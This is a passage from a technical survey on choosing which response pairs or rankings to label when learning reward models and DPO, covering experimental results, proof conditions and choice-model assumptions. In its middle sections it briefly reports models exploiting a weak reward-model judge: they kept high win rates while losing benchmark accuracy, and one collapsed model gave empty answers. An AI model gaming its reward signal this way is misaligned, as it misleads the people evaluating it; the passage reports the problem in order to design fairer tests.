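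| Entropy | Those with a predicted outcome closest to 50:50 |
| Maximum difference | Those with the largest difference in estimated reward |
| Coreset | A small subset that approximates training on the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | Those whose labels should reveal most about the parameters of a Bayesian model |

The researchers tested each reward network on 2,000 new prompts with 500 answers each. They measured how well it ranked the answers and how good its top choice was, according to the same kind of existing reward model. Both D-optimal rules did better and were more stable than the others. The results are learning curves, with no single figure for labels saved, so they show which rule is best more clearly than how much money it would save.

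The design-matrix rule did worse than the D-optimal rules, which suggests that estimating $p(1-p)$ can be worthwhile. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded the opposite from designs they updated only once, whereas here the learner re-estimates the probabilities after every batch.

Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules, while the other rules showed no clear trend. The way the researchers choose a batch may explain this. Finding the best 500 pairs out of 20,000 is too hard to do exactly, so they score each pair by how much the determinant for the whole pool would change if that pair's weight changed slightly, then take the pairs with the highest scores. A batch can therefore contain near copies of the same informative pair, as in the batch version of APO. With smaller batches, the past-aware rule can take the first label into account before it selects a copy. Retraining on 10,000 labels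 takes only a few minutes, so frequent updates are practical.

In a further experiment, the learner could compare answers to different prompts. Five hundred prompts with ten answers each give about 12.5 million pairs (the paper's figure of 25 million counts each pair twice). Allowing these comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, and the entropy rule improved most. A reward model can compare any two answers because it gives each one a number, but a person may have no sensible way to say whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of a tax form. This gain is therefore the least certain to carry over to human labellers.

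### Fresh answers from the model in training

Stored answers become less useful as a language model improves and stops writing answers like them. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, therefore let the current model write new answers in every round:

1. The researchers draw 1,000 prompts. The model writes three answers to each, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. For each pair, the learner computes the gradient of the difference in DPO reward, which is the direction in which a label would move the model's weights. It does this for a small set of added weights and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers.
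3. It selects 50 pairs one at a time, always taking the pair whose gradient is least like those already selected. This is the uncertainty measure $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, with gradients in place of fixed features.
4. A reward model labels the 50 pairs, and the language model trains on them for four epochs before the next round.

Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random selection, APO and Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. They used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. ActiveDPO's answers generally received the highest average reward, but on the Reddit summaries with Llama-2, the methods performed about equally well by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect the methods to differ less with larger models or noisy data. Their error bound holds for very wide, fully connected networks, and they leave part of the extension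 to language models for future work.

APO kept the original answers instead of using new ones, so its lower reward could come from old answers, worse selection or both. The comparison with random picking is a better test of selection.

A separate experiment with Gemma-2B shows why the learner's choices might need to depend on the model it is training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on two datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. The set that was best for one version gave the other its lowest win rate. If this is common, labels chosen for one model may work poorly for its successor.

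Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reach a less encouraging conclusion. They also let the current model write the answers, with about 10,000 examples per task, and trained for 625 steps. Their selection rule keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are most varied, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward. They measured how often a judge (a reward model or GPT-5) preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO, and how the trained model's accuracy changed on seven general benchmarks. The same judge also supplied the training labels. Here are some of their results for harmlessness, with means and standard deviations over three seeds:

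| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 ± 0.028 | 0.727 ± 0.022 | +0.20 ± 0.12 | −0.78 ± 0.44 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032 | 0.615 ± 0.017 | +1.18 ± 0.14 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.736 ± 0.029 | 0.727 ± 0.010 | +0.30 ± 0.56 | +0.23 ± 0.37 |
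| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 ± 0.029 | 0.785 ± 0.052 | +0.06 ± 0.24 | +1.18 ± 0.15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 0.685 ± 0.022 | 0.651 ± 0.031 | +0.33 ± 0.10 | +0.79 ± 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 ± 0.387 | 0.965 ± 0.003 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |

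With Skywork and GPT-5-mini as judges, random picking had a higher win rate than selection in five of six cases, by as much as 19 percentage points.

Selection looks much better in the last two rows, where some of the models trained on randomly chosen data collapsed. For Llama with the DeBERTa judge, two runs with a win rate of 0.96 and one with 0.29 would produce the reported figures, so a single failed run could explain the whole difference. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce the variation between runs when training is fragile, without making training more efficient in general.

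The win rate can also stay high when a model collapses. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model gave empty responses to all 16 prompts by step 500, yet its win rate was above 0.70.

### Why the two results differ

Oh and colleagues tested a rule that favours pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. If the estimates are right, these are the most lopsided pairs, which are usually poor choices under design theory. *Reviving The Classics* found that a similar rule did worse than D-optimal selection. Lin and colleagues found that the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which Oh and colleagues followed, did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that it can help early on, when the model is often confidently wrong, but stops helping as the estimates improve.

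The null result is therefore good evidence against this rule but much weaker evidence against optimal designs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule. They suspect random picking does well because the current model's answers are already varied and relevant, but their experiment can't confirm this because every run used fresh answers.

The positive result for ActiveDPO has a different weakness, which is that Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training pairs and to score the final answers. For the question-answering task, this was a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, which Oh and colleagues also used as their weak judge. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, models trained on its labels could win almost every comparison while losing accuracy on general benchmarks. Lin and colleagues used fifty labels per round, which probably left the model less opportunity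 to exploit the judge, but a higher score from this judge is still weak evidence of better answers.

Selection also takes computing time. Oh and colleagues report that one cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with their rule and 9 seconds with random picking. They consider this hard to justify, and they are right for labels from a reward model, but the overhead may not matter for human labels. If a cycle covers a batch of 64 pairs, selection adds less than 3 seconds per label, while Hui and Berberich's crowd workers needed 34 seconds for each comparison.

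For every pair it sends to a labeller, ActiveDPO must generate 60 answers and compute gradients for all of them, whereas random selection needs only two answers. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost far more than this computation. That is plausible for expert labellers, but the extra computation is justified only if ActiveDPO saves many human labels, and neither experiment used any.

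### Queries that the learner writes itself

A learner can have even more control if it also chooses the generative model's prompts. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) do this with images in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. Their learner builds four prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 over six steps, adding a word or phrase to each prompt at every step. The user sees the four resulting images at each step and picks a favourite, so one episode gives six choices and uses 24 images.

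The learner can't list all possible prompts, so it optimises how often each phrase should appear at each step. This turns an exponentially large problem into one that the Frank-Wolfe method can solve. The choice probabilities are unknown, so the learner assumes that each of the four images is equally likely to win. The main version computes the whole design before the first choice.

In one experiment, a formula simulated a user who likes images with "warm colors depicting bright sunshine", and the designed queries recovered this preference more efficiently than random ones. In another, GPT-4.1-mini chose images to match one of ten styles, such as watercolor or film noir. The researchers fitted the reward to between 60 and 300 choices and tested it on 60 others. With designed queries, it correctly predicted about 60% of the test choices, compared with 25% by chance. With random queries, accuracy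 fell when the reward was fitted to fewer choices.

The advantage is therefore largest with few labels, which is the situation of a service that adapts to one person. But accuracy with designed queries hardly changed between 60 and 300 choices, so something other than the number of labels, perhaps the linear reward, was probably limiting it. GPT-4.1-mini received a written description of the style, whereas a real user may have no such description in mind and may choose less consistently.

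The largest budget required 1,200 training images. Looking at four images is quick, but each choice is worth only about one and a half pairwise comparisons.

Schacht and colleagues also let four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, write the prompts freely. Training increased the determinant of the information matrix, and each copy came to write a distinct kind of prompt. This shows that the optimisation works without a fixed list of phrases, but it does not show that the optimisation saves labels.

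### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test should separate the effect of better selection from the effects of fresher answers, more labelling work and an easily fooled judge.

1. Report who wrote the candidate responses, when they wrote them, and which pairs the learner could form. If the method writes new answers, run four versions: stored answers with random picking, stored answers with selection, fresh answers with random picking, and fresh answers with selection. The comparison between ActiveDPO and APO could not separate selection from freshness because it lacked these versions.

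2. Give every method the same labelling time, and report the number of queries as well. Selection rules often pick close contests, which may take people longer to judge. Suppose a random pair takes 30 seconds and a selected pair takes 45. Then 700 selected pairs need 31,500 seconds of work and 1,000 random pairs need 30,000, so a 30% saving in labels saves no time at all. Counting calls to a labeller has the same problem. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, count one ranking of three to five images as one call to a vision-language model, against four or eight calls per round for pairwise methods. This makes sense for a model, but a person needs longer to rank five images than to compare two.

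3. Include random picking and at least one rule based only on diversity, such as clustering or a D-optimal design that ignores the labels. Otherwise a complicated rule may get credit for simply avoiding near copies. Run the baselines at several budgets, so that readers can see how many random labels would match the selected ones. Change the type of label separately from the selection rule. Katkuri and colleagues do this by drawing the images uniformly at random for every method.

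4. Use people to label the training pairs and to judge the final answers, with different people for the two tasks. The test prompts should be a random sample that the selection rule has never seen. Judges should not know which method produced an answer.

5. Measure general abilities and response length as well as the win rate. A model that returns nothing should not pass the test. Length can also affect selection: Lin and colleagues had to rescale their gradients because the size of a gradient depends on the length of the answer, although their paper gives the direction of this bias in two opposite ways.

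6. Run enough seeds to detect the expected gain, and show every run. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the win rate often had a standard deviation of about 0.03 when training did not collapse. With three runs per method, a difference must then be about 7 percentage points to stand out from the noise at the usual 5% level. With ten runs, about 3 points are enough.

Running each of the four versions ten times, with 1,000 human labels per run at 34 seconds per label, would take about 380 hours of labelling, plus the time to judge the final answers.

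## Deciding whether a result for given sets carries over

A developer looking for a theorem to rely on will often find one for a slightly different setting. The theorem may assume given lists when the developer can compose new ones, or a precomputed design when the developer updates the design after every label. Some results still hold in the developer's setting, some hold only in a weaker form, and some fail completely. The outcome depends on which pairs the theorem covers, the steps of its proof, how the learner chose its queries, the objective, and the assumptions about how people choose.

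### Pairs that no list contains

Dope's guarantee limits the error in estimated differences between responses on the same list. A system trained on the labels may later have to compare responses that never shared a list, and the guarantee doesn't directly limit the error for those pairs.

Sometimes there is an indirect limit. Suppose every difference within a list is off by at most 0.1, and the lists contain pages 1 and 2, pages 2 and 3, pages 3 and 4, and pages 4 and 5. The difference between pages 1 and 5 is the sum of four listed differences, so it can be off by up to 0.4, and its squared error can be 16 times as large. More generally, if an unlisted feature difference $z$ is a weighted sum of listed ones,

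$$z=\sum_i c_i z_i,$$

then its error is at most $\sum_i |c_i|$ times the largest listed error. In the earlier example with four responses, the weights were 5 and −5, which allows an error ten times as large. If no weighted sum produces $z$, there is no limit at all. The smallest possible value of $\sum_i|c_i|$ depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it with a linear program before paying for any labels.

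Thekumparampil and colleagues remove the problem by treating every set of $K$ responses as a list and applying the theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues to all these sets at once. After $T$ rankings, the total squared error within any set is at most on the order of $K^6d^2\log(1/\delta)/T$. Any two responses belong to some set of $K$, so the theorem covers every pair.

The proof bounds the total error over all pairs by using a small number of sets that together contain every pair. It assumes that $K$ is even and $N/K$ is a whole number.

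1. Divide the $N$ responses into $2N/K$ groups of $K/2$.
2. Merge every two groups into a set of $K$. Any two responses now share at least one set, whether they started in the same group or in different ones.
3. Add up the theorem's bound over the merged sets.

With 100 responses and sets of ten, there are 20 groups of five. They form 190 merged sets, which contain all 4,950 pairs. Thekumparampil and colleagues count more generously and allow up to $4N^2/K^2$ sets, or 400 in this case. The result is

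$$\sum_{j<k}\big(z_{jk}^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{4N^2}{K^2}\cdot\frac{K^6d^2\log(1/\delta)}{T} \;=\; \frac{4N^2K^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms from the original theorem. No labeller has to see the merged sets, which appear only in the proof. The optimal design limits the error on every set of $K$, including those it never queries.

The factor $N^2$ matters less than it seems to, because it mostly reflects the number of pairs, $N(N-1)/2$. Dividing by that number leaves an average squared error of order $K^4d^2/T$, however many responses there are. The remaining $K^4$ comes from Zhu and colleagues' bound for rankings, which is probably loose.

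Bounding the number of wrongly ordered pairs takes no covering argument, since each pair needs only one set that contains it. Thekumparampil and colleagues limit the expected fraction of wrongly ordered pairs to

$$\frac{4}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\exp\left(-\frac{T\kappa^2\Delta_{jk}^2}{2d}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{jk}$ is the true difference in reward and $\kappa$ a positive constant. This looks much stronger than Dope's bound for rankings, which has $K^4$ in the denominator and an extra $d$ in the exponent. But they seem to have taken the formula from another version of the Dope paper, so the difference between the two formulas isn't evidence that composing sets reduces the error.

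The larger difficulty is computational, because the theorem assumes the learner has found the exact optimum over all 17 trillion candidate sets. If the largest variance is $1.2d$ instead of $d$, the squared-error bound rises by 20%.

Thekumparampil and colleagues also describe an extension to several prompts, in which the candidates are all sets of $K$ responses to the same prompt. With 5,000 prompts, 100 responses per prompt and sets of five, there are about 376 billion candidates. A single design over all of them could share labels across prompts, unlike the separate runs of DopeWolfe that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline.

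### A set without the contrast that matters

One step in the proof of M-AUPO's guarantee requires the learner to choose its own sets. The proof therefore doesn't cover a developer's existing collection of long lists, though the developer may want to use M-AUPO because its guarantee improves with longer rankings.

For a given prompt, the final policy loses reward only if it picks something other than the best response. Let $P_t$ be the pair made up of the best response to the prompt in round $t$ and the response that the final policy would pick. If the learner knows the difference between these two precisely, the policy can't lose much. The proof therefore has to show that the uncertainty about $P_t$ falls, even though the learner doesn't know which pair it is. With the score $f_t$ from M-AUPO's selection rule, and leaving out constants and some early rounds, the argument of Lee and colleagues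 is

$$\sum_t\sqrt{f_t(P_t)}\;\le\;\sum_t\sqrt{f_t(S_t)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_t\frac{1}{|S_t|}}\;\sqrt{\sum_t|S_t|\,f_t(S_t)}.$$

The first inequality holds because M-AUPO starts with the highest-scoring pair and never lowers the score, so the finished set scores at least as high as any pair, including $P_t$.

The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last factor is of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms, because it adds up the new information in each ranking, and the total information to learn about $d$ weights is limited. If all sets have $K$ responses, the factor before it is $\sqrt{T/K}$, so longer rankings give a smaller bound. Multiplying these factors by the error in the weights, also of order $\sqrt d$, and dividing by $T$ gives $d/\sqrt{KT}$.

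If someone else chose the sets, the first inequality can fail. Suppose every set contains $K$ versions of the bare Ramaphosa answer, which differ only in wording that the features don't record. Each has the feature vector (1, 0), so all the feature differences are zero, and so is the set's score, however large $K$ is. The learner learns nothing about names or caveats from ranking these answers. But the pair $P_t$ might consist of the bare answer and the Zuma answer, and that pair has a positive score.

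A learner that starts with both weights at zero still has both at zero after 10,000 such rankings. All answers then tie, and if the policy breaks the tie in favour of the Zuma answer, it loses two points. A developer who put $d=2$, $K=100$ and $T=10{,}000$ into the main term of M-AUPO's bound would expect a loss of about 0.002.

Ranking answers that barely differ provides little information about the caveat. If the answers' caveat features differ by at most 0.01, a ranking of ten answers contains at most 0.000225 units of Fisher information about the caveat. A single comparison of the bare answer with the cautious one contains 0.197 units, as much as about 870 of those rankings.

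A weaker guarantee still holds if each given set contains every response that the policy may choose for that prompt, because $P_t$ is then always inside the set. With rank-breaking, $|S_t|f_t(S_t)$ is a sum over all pairs in the set, so it is at least $2f_t(P_t)$, the contribution of $P_t$ alone. Lee and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the rest of their argument gives a gap of order $d/\sqrt T$. The learner still converges, although the proof no longer shows that longer lists help. If all the contests in a set are about equally close, adding responses can't lower the score, and longer lists help again.

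Before using the bound, a developer should check whether the given sets contain the responses that the finished system will choose from. They do if a search engine only reorders pages that labellers have already ranked, but not if the engine also retrieves pages from outside that pool or if a language model will write new answers after training.

### Labels that influence later queries

Dope's error bounds assume that the labels had no influence on which lists the learner queried. For scores, Mukherjee and colleagues write the error in a prediction as a weighted sum of the noise in the labels,

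$$z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)=\sum_t w_t\eta_t,$$

where the weights $w_t$ depend only on $z$ and the feature vectors that the learner queried. If the learner settled its queries in advance, these weights are fixed numbers, and the noise averages out in the usual way. If it chose later queries in response to earlier scores, the weights depend on the noise, and the standard calculation no longer applies.

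A learner that uses earlier scores to decide whether to collect more can get a biased average, even if each score is unbiased. Suppose a response has a true reward of 0, and each labeller scores it +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner that always collects two scores will get the right answer on average. Another learner collects a second score only if the first was +1. Half the time it stops with an average of −1. Otherwise, it ends with an average of +1 or 0, each equally likely. Its expected estimate is therefore $-\tfrac12+\tfrac14=-0.25$.

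Checking the results repeatedly causes a related problem. If a learner computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals will miss the true value about 19% of the time.

An adaptive learner needs a bound that holds in every round, even when queries depend on earlier labels. Lee and colleagues use such a bound for M-AUPO. Its width grows with the square root of $d$, even for a single pair, and grows slowly with the number of rounds.

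Fixed designs allow much narrower intervals for a pair chosen in advance. Under Dope's model for scores, the error for such a pair exceeds $2.45\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$ in a given direction (too high or too low) at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of features. Here $M$ is the sum of the outer products of all the feature vectors queried. The theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues covers every possible $z$ at once, but with 100 features its multiplier is 40.3 instead of 2.45.

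A bound for adaptive data also holds for a precomputed design, since such a design is a selection rule that ignores the labels. The intervals are still valid, though wider than necessary. However, a bound proved only for precomputed designs may not hold for adaptive data.

Developers can't always easily tell which kind of data they have. In the plug-in designs that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the first batch of labels determined the second batch of queries, and the learner fitted its weights to both batches, so the fixed-design bound does not apply to that estimate. Even a finished, published dataset can have the same problem if its developer used each round of labels to train the model that wrote the next round's answers, because earlier labels then influenced later comparisons.

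One solution is to work in stages. The learner computes a design for each stage and draws conclusions about that stage only from its new labels, so the fixed-design bounds apply again. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that optimal designs become adaptive algorithms if the learner eliminates options between stages. However, the learner can't combine all its labels in one estimate, which is also why Zhao and Jun's second algorithm needs new labels for pairs it has already queried.

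### Who supplies the prompt, and what counts as success

Dueling bandits and online learning to rank both collect preferences over many rounds, but they don't directly fit the problem of choosing lists because their learners control a different part of the problem. In online learning to rank, the learner chooses the results for a query that a user has typed, whereas Dope chooses a query whose results are already fixed.

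Mukherjee and colleagues explain that treating each given list as the context in a contextual dueling bandit doesn't work, because the environment supplies the context and the learner picks only which two responses to compare. In the earlier example with one rare list among 100, every list has only two responses, so the learner would have nothing to choose and could not request more labels on the rare list.

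Treating each list as an option, or arm, of an ordinary bandit doesn't work either. A bandit algorithm looks for the arm with the highest payoff, but the value of querying a list is the information it adds, which shrinks each time the learner queries it. Mukherjee and colleagues also distinguish their problem from fixed-budget best-arm identification. Both limit the number of queries, but best-arm identification looks for the single best arm, while Dope has to sort every list.

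Even when the learner controls the same things, a result may not carry over if the objective differs. A dueling bandit with low regret has to stop showing bad responses fairly soon. Saha and Gaillard (2024) point out in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves* that when regret is measured against the best item, the optimal choice is to put that item in every slot. But comparing an item with itself provides no information.

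Suppose a bandit chooses among the three answers about the South African president and has a total regret of 100 points after 10,000 rounds. Each comparison of the bare answer with the Zuma answer adds one point of regret, the average of the two answers' losses, so the bandit can have made at most 100 such comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference between the two answers is about 0.3. A design that used half of its 10,000 labels on that pair would reduce it to about 0.04.

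The regret bound is still useful to a developer who only needs one good answer. The bandit lost 100 points over 10,000 rounds, so picking at random from the answers it showed would lose 0.01 points on average. The bound guarantees little about how well the learner would rank the worse answers.

### Retail shelves and labelling tasks

Lee and colleagues call the responses shown to a labeller an assortment, a term from retail. In the retail problem, a shop decides which products to display, and each customer buys one or leaves without buying. Saha and Gaillard list fine-tuning language models among the applications of this framework. Some of the statistics apply to labelling, but the usual retail objective does not.

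Let $v_i$ be the attractiveness of product $i$, which corresponds to $e$ raised to the reward in the Plackett-Luce model, and let $v_0$ be the attractiveness of buying nothing. If the shop displays the set $S$ and earns $r_i$ from each sale of product $i$, its expected revenue per customer is

$$R(S)=\sum_{i\in S} r_i\,\frac{v_i}{v_0+\sum_{j\in S}v_j}.$$

For example, a shop sells one lamp for 10 euros with attractiveness 1 and another for 4 euros with attractiveness 2. Buying nothing has attractiveness 1.

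| Lamps displayed | Customers who buy a lamp | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive only | 50% | €5.00 |
| Cheap only | 67% | €2.67 |
| Both | 75% | €4.50 |

The shop earns most if it doesn't display the cheap lamp, although customers prefer that lamp two to one. An algorithm that maximises revenue will therefore learn to stop displaying the two lamps together, but someone studying preferences would want to see customers choose between them. A proof that such an algorithm quickly finds the assortment that earns most doesn't show that it learns what people like.

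Saha and Gaillard also study a simpler objective, in which the learner tries to display the $m$ most attractive products and ignores prices. This is closer to preference learning, but the learner still incurs regret when it displays less attractive products, so a good algorithm soon displays them rarely and collects little data about them.

The feedback also differs, because a purchase shows only which option the customer liked best. That is far less information than a ranking of the whole set, as in the earlier comparison of winners and rankings.

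The option of buying nothing has no counterpart in most labelling tasks, and many retail algorithms depend on it. It gives attractiveness a fixed reference point. If half of the customers who see only the expensive lamp buy it, that lamp must be as attractive as buying nothing. The first algorithm of Saha and Gaillard estimates every product this way, from

$$v_i=\frac{p_{i0}}{1-p_{i0}},$$

where $p_{i0}$ is the chance that a customer buys product $i$, given that the customer either buys it or buys nothing, and $v_0=1$. If labellers must always choose a response, $p_{i0}$ is 1 and the formula gives infinity.

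Earlier algorithms made this worse by assuming that buying nothing is at least as attractive as any single product, and by offering the same set repeatedly until a customer bought nothing. Saha and Gaillard's algorithms do neither. The regret bound for their first algorithm still grows with $v_{\max}^{3/2}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest attractiveness relative to buying nothing. If 99 customers buy the best product for every one who buys nothing, this factor is about 985. Their second algorithm compares products with a reference that it chooses adaptively, which removes the dependence on $v_{\max}$ in the long run. A developer could also give labellers a real no-choice option, such as "none of these answers is acceptable", which would make the formula usable and show whether the best answer in a set is any good.

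The estimation theory carries over better than the objective. Each pick in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the same formula as a customer's purchase from the remaining products. Lee and colleagues therefore apply a confidence bound from work on retail choice to rankings, replacing the number of customers with the total number of picks. The bound doesn't depend on revenue, which is the shop's objective.

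The symbol $K$ can also mean different things in the two literatures. Saha and Gaillard's main regret bounds grow as $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, where $K$ is the number of products in the catalogue. The learner can display at most $m$ of them at once. These bounds don't conflict with M-AUPO's, which shrinks as $K$ grows, because M-AUPO's $K$ is the size of the set.

### When the other options change the choice

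All the results above that combine labels from different sets assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which lets the learner use a label from one set to predict choices in another. This assumption can fail when similar responses split votes, as the bare answer and its near copy did in an earlier section. There is also evidence of the opposite effect, in which a new option attracts votes to the one it resembles.

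In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported an experiment on choices between products. They added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the existing products but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the decoy, but adding it increased the share who chose the product that was clearly better than the decoy.

The same could happen with answers from a language model. Suppose 100 labellers compare a brief answer with a detailed one and split evenly. The developer then shows another 100 labellers the same two answers and a decoy, a badly organised version of the detailed answer. The decoy is plainly worse than the detailed answer but hard to compare with the brief one.

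| Set shown | Votes for brief | Votes for detailed | Votes for decoy | Estimated lead of detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 50 | 50 | – | 0 |
| Three answers, as Plackett-Luce predicts | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Three answers, with a decoy effect | 35 | 60 | 5 | 0.54 |

The last estimate is $\log(60/35)$. If the learner combines the 100 labels on two answers with the 100 labels on three, it counts 110 votes for the detailed answer and 85 for the brief one, and the estimated lead is 0.26. The estimate now depends on how often the learner used each set, so two developers who hire the same labellers but use different designs will get different rewards. Collecting more labels will make each developer more confident but won't remove the difference.

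Context effects matter more for chosen sets than for given ones. A learner that composes sets may place the same two responses alongside many different others, and it treats the results as interchangeable. The covering argument also requires them to be interchangeable, because it assumes that each pair has a single true difference in reward. With given sets, the context effects in each set at least stay the same, but they still bias the weights that the learner applies to every other set.

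The evidence is less clear for long texts than for products. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that decoys work mainly when the options are described by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, and that the effect largely disappears when people see pictures or experience the options directly. A language model's answers are text rather than tables of numbers, so the effect may be weaker than in the original experiment. The votes that Hui and Berberich collected were almost always transitive when workers had to choose, but that doesn't rule out decoy effects, because the workers never saw more than two documents at a time.

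Scores can depend on context too. Falk Scholer and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who began a session with only irrelevant documents gave higher relevance grades to later documents than people who began with more relevant ones. So a developer can't avoid the problem just by replacing rankings with absolute scores.

### Reasons to keep the simpler model

Despite these failures, independence of irrelevant alternatives is often a sensible approximation. Without some assumption that links different sets, a label on one set gives the learner no information about any other, so the learner would have to estimate separate choice probabilities for every possible set. Plackett-Luce replaces all these probabilities with $d$ weights.

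The error from the assumption may also be smaller than the noise. For two evenly matched responses, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ comparisons. If context effects shift the estimate by 0.1, the shift is smaller than the standard error when the learner has fewer than 400 comparisons. With so little data, a model with more parameters could easily make worse predictions.

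A developer can also test the assumption by picking a few pairs, showing each pair to some labellers on its own and to others with a third response, and comparing the odds. With 400 labellers in each group, the decoy effect above would stand out. The detailed answer would get 50% of the votes in the first group and 63% of the votes not given to the decoy in the second, a difference of almost four standard errors.

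If the assumption fails, the right replacement depends on how it fails. A nested logit model handles near copies by grouping similar responses so that they compete mainly with each other. Saha and Gaillard mention other models that researchers have used for assortments. In a Mallows model, people's rankings scatter around one central order. In a Markov chain model, a customer who can't find a preferred product switches to a substitute with some probability.

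None of these models can produce the decoy effect. In all of them, each person ranks all the options and picks the highest-ranked one available, so adding an option can't increase the votes for any other. But the detailed answer rose from 50 votes to 60 when the decoy appeared. To represent that increase, a model needs features that depend on the whole set, such as whether a response is clearly better than another one in the set.

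Mukherjee and colleagues expect optimal designs to work for any feedback model that a learner can fit by maximum likelihood, so a developer could in principle compute a design for a model with set-dependent features. But DopeWolfe could no longer add up stored pair scores for such a model, because the feature difference between two responses would change from set to set. The learner would have to recalculate it for every set it considers.

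Showing labellers only two responses at a time is a simpler solution, since no third response can influence the choice. But it loses the extra information that longer rankings provide when the model holds. As a compromise, a developer can use larger sets to find the clearly bad responses and pairs to decide between the close ones. A modest context effect won't change which responses are clearly bad.
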